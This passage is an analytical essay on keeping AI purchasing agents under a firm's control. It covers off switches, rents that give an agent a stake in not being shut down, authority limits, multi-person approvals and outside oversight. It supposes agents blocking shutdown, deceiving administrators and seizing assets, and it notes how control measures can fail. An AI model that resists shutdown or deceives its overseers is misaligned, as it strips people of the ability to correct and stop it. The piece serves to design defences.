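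Conitzer lists the conditions under which this would prevent dangerous AI. The designers must anticipate every dangerous ability and provide a way to reach the switch that takes less ability than doing serious damage. AI must improve gradually enough for them to test a system that can reach the switch before they build one that can do serious damage. That system must use the switch at once, without first changing the world to make sure its shutdown is permanent. People must then stop building stronger systems.

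The last condition is the hardest to believe. A company whose agent keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to move the switch further away and try again. Conitzer raises this problem and also worries that an agent might waste its time looking for the switch. Worse, the agent might find the switch only after years of useful work. A firm that had dismissed its purchasing staff would then suddenly have no one to do its purchasing, even though nobody had threatened it.

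### Pay that makes shutdown costly

These proposals try to make an agent care less about staying in operation, while economic remedies such as efficiency wages, postponed rewards and future trade make it care more. Su points out that anything that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose if it is terminated.

In the kickback example, the firm had to offer a rent of 80 to keep the agent honest when escaping the penalty cost only 20. The agent would lose the same 80 if the firm shut it down to replace it with a better model, even if it had done nothing wrong. If blocking the shutdown cost the agent 60, it would gain 20 by blocking it, and the threat of dismissal would no longer keep it honest. The rent works only if blocking a shutdown costs the agent more than 80.

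Su recommends giving new agents little authority and making agents easy to reset, so that the firm can end an agent's accumulated standing without negotiating. Resets reduce *d*, the weight the agent can sensibly give to its future with the firm. The agent then has less reason to resist shutdown, but also less reason to behave well for the sake of later rewards.

Immediate rewards avoid part of this tension. When Su removed the agents' long-term standing from a simulation, the return on resources fell by only 0.1%, because the bonuses for each task already made effort worthwhile. This result depends on the numbers Su chose, but a firm that can check results quickly and pay for them at once may not need its agent to care about the long term. With an agent of Thornley's kind, the firm would have to rely on immediate rewards, because dismissal wouldn't deter the agent and any reward or penalty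 would have to reach it while it was running.

### Keeping the principal able to stop or replace the agent

A firm can't yet confirm that training has given its agent any of these dispositions, so it also needs protection that works regardless of what the agent wants.

Keeping another supplier ready raises the firm's disagreement payoff, which limits what an agent can extract, just as collateral limits how far a borrower can negotiate down a debt. The firm might send a tenth of its orders to another company's model. If that model saved a quarter less on each order, the firm would lose $30,000 of its $1.2 million in yearly savings.

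Giving the agent little authority at first reduces both the gain from misconduct and the prize for seizing control. By the loyalty condition, an agent that earns no rent stays loyal only if

prize ≤ penalty × (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With a penalty of $100,000, the firm can safely put $900,000 within the agent's reach when p is 10%, but only about $233,000 when p is 30%. Employers usually give people more authority as they prove more able. With an agent whose aims are uncertain, greater ability can be a reason to give it less. The cost is the savings the firm loses to caution, since people have to handle the larger orders or nobody does. The firm also can't learn much from good behavior when little is at stake, because a patient agent would behave well in order to get more authority.

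Moving assets out of the agent's reach limits X, the amount it can take or destroy. If its credentials work only on an account holding $500,000, the firm's other $9.5 million is safe from direct theft and from mistakes. Someone then has to top up the account and approve larger payments, which takes time and may lose the firm a few good deals. The agent could still talk an employee into moving the money, and the measure doesn't protect people outside the firm.

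Dividing control rights lowers p. Suppose the agent needs two administrators to approve any increase in its access, and has a 10% chance of deceiving each one. If the deceptions are independent, its chance of success is 1%, down from 10% with a single administrator. For an agent that could take $11 million and would face a penalty of $100,000, the rent needed to keep it loyal falls from $1.01 million to $11,000. The chance stays at 10% if the same trick works on both, such as when they rely on the same faulty software. Extra approvals also slow the work, and each approver gains a veto to bargain with.

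Stopping the agent should require only one person, because if two had to agree, either could keep it running. This makes needless interruptions more likely. If five people could each halt the agent, and each did so by mistake on 1% of days, purchasing would stop on about 5% of days. A halt also can't limit damage until someone notices a problem and raises the alarm.

A firm can also make commitments that change what each side would get if later talks broke down. It should be able to do this while it still has leverage, before it reorganizes its business around the agent. The firm could have the provider promise to keep the present model available for three years and to hand over the supplier records every month. Courts can enforce that promise against the provider, whatever the agent wants. The firm could also make the agent's access expire every month unless a manager renews it, so that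 the agent loses access in a dispute without anyone having to revoke it. The provider will charge for its promise, and purchasing may stop if a manager is on vacation and doesn't renew the agent's access. The fixed terms may also turn out badly, and the firm will be less free to change them.

### Who checks the people with the switch

Conitzer notes that an off switch helps only if the people who control it can judge when to use it and then act on that judgment. They may be tempted to keep an AI running because they benefit from it. The machine-parts firm, for example, had reason to run an agent that might do far more harm to others than the firm could pay for. A faster switch wouldn't change that firm's decision. Someone who would bear more of the harm, or who represents the people who would, also needs the right to halt the agent.

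An outsider with the right to shut the agent off may misuse that right in other ways. A regulator who gets no credit for the agent's useful work may stop it too readily, or demand favors for leaving it on. A provider can do the same to customers that depend on its model. This is ordinary hold-up, with the off switch as leverage, and a customer with a working substitute is less vulnerable to it.

The right to direct an agent is more dangerous than the right to stop it. Someone who can give the purchasing agent orders and change its permissions can use it to take anything it can access, whereas someone who can only halt it can interrupt the firm's business but can't take the firm's money. The loyalty condition then applies to the administrator as well, who may gain more by taking those assets than by keeping the job. Even a firm that trusts its agent completely has a reason to require several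 people's consent for changes to the agent's instructions and permissions.

Those who hold power over an agent can check one another, so an endless chain of supervisors isn't needed. For example, a regulator could halt the agent and a court could overturn the halt, while the company could appeal but not restart the agent in the meantime. None of them should choose its own overseer, and each needs its own source of information. A regulator that relies on summaries written by the company's AI has formal authority but little real authority. If the company, the regulator and the court all use the same AI model to read the agent's records, a single flaw in that model could mislead all three.
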